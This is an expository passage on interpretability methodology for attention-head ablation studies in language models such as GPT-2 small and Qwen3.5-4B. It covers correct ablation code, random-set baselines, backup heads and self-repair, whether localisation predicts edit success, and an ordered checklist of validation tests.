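Even in GPT-2, code meant to ablate a head can remove something else. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by then, so the slice contains a little of each. The correct version zeroes the slice before the projection. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Rahul describes the slot labels as identifiers for hooks in the code,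 so anyone who reuses them should check where the hooks are placed.

Rahul lists Qwen3.5-4B as the base model, but the model card describes it as post-trained, meaning it was trained further after pretraining. Rahul did not run the same tests on the pretrained version, so the results don't show whether, or how much, post-training changed the way the six slots work. Comparing the two versions would show whether the slots changed, and weight grafting could show whether any change affects recall.

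### Random heads and fresh prompts

Ablating any six late heads might lower the logit difference considerably. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to ablate random sets of six late heads for comparison, and should test the chosen heads on facts that weren't used to choose them.

Huang did both for copying in GPT-2 small. Half of the examples served to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half served to test them. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The p-value is

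$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is how many of them match or beat the chosen one. None of 1,000 did, so $p$ is about 0.001.

These are averages of single-head ablations. A control for Rahul's six slots would need to ablate random sets of six together, each with two slots from layer 23 and one each from layers 19, 26, 27 and 31. With a model of this size and 109 pairs, this would take little compute.

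A random baseline still doesn't show that the heads are specific to a task. When Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic, the five heads were only weakly distinguishable from random ones ($p = 0.078$), and even less so in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). The heads clearly matter more than most, but perhaps for many things besides copying. The choice of score also mattered because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so damage to arithmetic could lower log probability but not accuracy. The "energy" prompt may hide damage in the same way.

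Experimenters also need to test many random sets, because they can't tell from a single set how much the results vary. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B raised the score from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Eight other random sets gave an average of 8.02 per cent, with results ranging from 0.65 to 28.30. In OLMo 1B, the results for random sets differed by only about one percentage point.

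A matched comparison can also show that an effect is not specific to the heads being tested. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looked for attention heads that emerge when post-training teaches a model to reason. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five of the new heads lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50. Mean-ablating five heads from the base model's set had the same effect.

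This kind of baseline can make a result very clear. Wang used the weights alone to sort GPT-2 small's heads into communities, then fixed the outputs of one community of 30 heads at their averages. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the prompt. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9 per cent. The five heads that researchers would normally identify as the copying heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent, so the usual short list omits much of the mechanism.

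### Retrieving an address from the prompt

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) reports several of the missing tests, and its five models include Qwen3.5-4B. Each model received a record with a website and its IP address, then was asked for one of the two. Because the answer is always in the prompt, the task requires copying and provides no direct evidence about facts stored in the weights.

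The researchers ablated every candidate head, tested the top 50 by patching, and kept heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt three control tasks. They also discarded heads that responded to networking vocabulary alone. To test sufficiency, they copied the selected heads' outputs from a prompt that asked for the address into a prompt that asked for the website's category. The table shows how much this raised the log probability of the address.

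| Model | Selected heads | Rise, selected heads | Rise, same number of random heads | Neuron ranked first by ablation and by correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 of 128 | 9.35 | −1.03 | Same neuron |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 1,152 | 1.22 | 0.06 | Same head, different neuron |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 128 | 2.04 | 0.21 | Different heads |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 of 280 | 3.33 | −0.45 | Same head, different neuron |
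| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 of 224 | 0.18 | −0.17 | Same head, different neuron |

In Qwen3.5-4B, a rise of 9.35 in log probability makes the address more than ten thousand times as likely, though an address that started out very improbable may still be unlikely. Corrupting the same nine heads at the last token of the normal prompt lowered the log probability by only 0.103, or about 10 per cent in probability. These heads can deliver an address, but the model barely depends on them at that position, so an ablation study alone would have missed most of their role. The comparison gives no spread across different random sets, so the small differences in Gemma-4-E2B are weak evidence.

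A "neuron" here is one dimension of a head's output. Kadir and colleagues ranked neurons by how much damage ablating them did and by how well their activity indicated that the model was retrieving network information. The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in one of five models, so correlation is a poor substitute for intervention here, as it is with sparse features.

Classifiers that read the selected heads still worked on address records from another source, with an AUROC of at least 0.971. On those records, classifiers that read the best single neuron fell below chance in three of the five models, although two of those three had scored 0.969 or higher on the original data.

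A second search method, which removed a growing group of heads, found sets that shared only three to five of their 20 heads with the sets from the first method. Removing either method's sets did about equal damage, so a group of heads can pass every test without being the only group that would.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the top neuron belongs to head 1 of layer 15, which isn't among Rahul's six slots. Copying an address and recalling a chemical symbol may well use different heads, but nobody has tested both tasks with the same procedure.

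### When other components take over

Backup heads can also make an important head look unimportant in an ablation. The best-known case is GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

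A backup head may do almost nothing in the intact model, so ordinary ablation can't distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head $u$ twice, with and without the main group $S$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. This score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. They also removed wrong groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth, and the score fell to 0.40. So these backups respond to the loss of those three heads in particular.

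Compensation occurs in factual recall too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 factual prompts. When they removed a middle layer, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and late feedforward networks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

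For single heads the effect is less regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that it varies greatly from token to token and sometimes more than makes up for the loss. They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of it to the final normalisation, which divides the vector by its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the normalisation scales up the contributions that remain. This can happen even when the removed head is in the last layer, as L31H14 is.

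Using the logit difference limits this problem. If the remaining vector grows by 2 per cent, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, but a logit difference of 2.3 gains less than 0.05. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to hide much of L31H14's effect in Rahul's results. The last feedforward network could hide more of it, and several later layers could compensate for the slots in layers 19 to 27.

Researchers disagree about what compensation is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of it reflects opposition already present in the intact model. Some heads oppose the answer in proportion to the heads that support it, and they oppose it less when that support disappears. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both added support and reduced opposition in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying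 contributed less. On either account, the drop after an ablation reflects both the loss of a head and the response of the rest of the model.

The 1.320 in Rahul's study may therefore understate what the six slots contribute in an ordinary run. Rahul also ablated each slot individually, so a quick check would be to see whether the combined drop is much larger than the sum of the individual drops. If it is, the slots were compensating for one another. Finding backups among the other 890 slots would require the conditional test.

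### Where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the best way to change a fact is to edit the weights where a localisation method finds it. They found that localisation failed to predict where edits work. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* describes the result as a frequent mismatch between the layers that localisation methods identify and the layers that are most effective to edit.

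The same paper suggests that an edit may succeed because it changes a step that the answer has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. For 2,000 facts per model, the researchers looked for routes, small sets of layers that could build up the answer at the subject's tokens. They found an alternative route for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7 per cent in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the main route finished around layer 5 on average, and the alternative around layer 14. The researchers made no edits to test their explanation, and they don't know whether the models use the alternative routes in ordinary runs.

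They also show that the subject's vector can be necessary for the answer without being sufficient. Replacing that vector from the end of the main route onwards ruined the answer for 99.5 per cent of facts in Llama. Supplying the finished vector to the later layers, with all the earlier ones corrupted, restored the answer for only 55.5 per cent.

Among the six slots in Qwen3.5-4B, a successful edit to L31H14 would not prove that the model stores silver's symbol there. The head is in the last layer, close to the output, so changing it can change the answer wherever the fact came from. A failed edit would not rule the head out either, because other heads could still supply the old answer.

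### The tests in order

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines many of these checks in one study of a small physics transformer with 16 heads. It uses ablation to find candidate heads and path patching to trace the connections between them, then tests the result against smaller and random circuits. The same six heads ranked highest in five separately trained copies. Retraining a large language model five times is rarely possible, but the following tests need only the trained weights. Their order matters because a mistake in an early test can invalidate the later ones.

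1. **Check the intervention.** Confirm that the code removes one head before the output projection and leaves the others unchanged, and note which kind of layer the head belongs to. This excludes ablating a mixture of heads under one head's name.
2. **Use separate facts to choose and to test.** Include new wordings as well as new subjects. This excludes heads that stand out by luck or respond only to one template.
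3. **Report the starting logit difference and the accuracy.** Give both for the controls too. This excludes a control that looks unaffected because it had nothing to lose.
4. **Ablate many random sets of the same size from the same layers.** This excludes the possibility that any six late heads would have done as much damage.
5. **Ablate the heads on other tasks that the model does well.** This excludes heads that the model needs for language in general.
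6. **Search for backups after removing the group.** This excludes mistaking a small drop for a small role.
7. **Restore only these heads in a corrupted run.** Their outputs from the "silver" prompt should bring back silver's symbol on the "lead" prompt, and random sets should not. This excludes heads that the model needs but that don't carry the particular answer.
8. **Test each connection in the proposed path.** Turn off the early signal or feature, hold the late heads at their normal outputs, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This excludes treating separate influences on the answer as one pathway.
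9. **Repeat the tests in the pretrained model, then graft weights between the two versions.** This excludes crediting finetuning with machinery that pretraining had already built.
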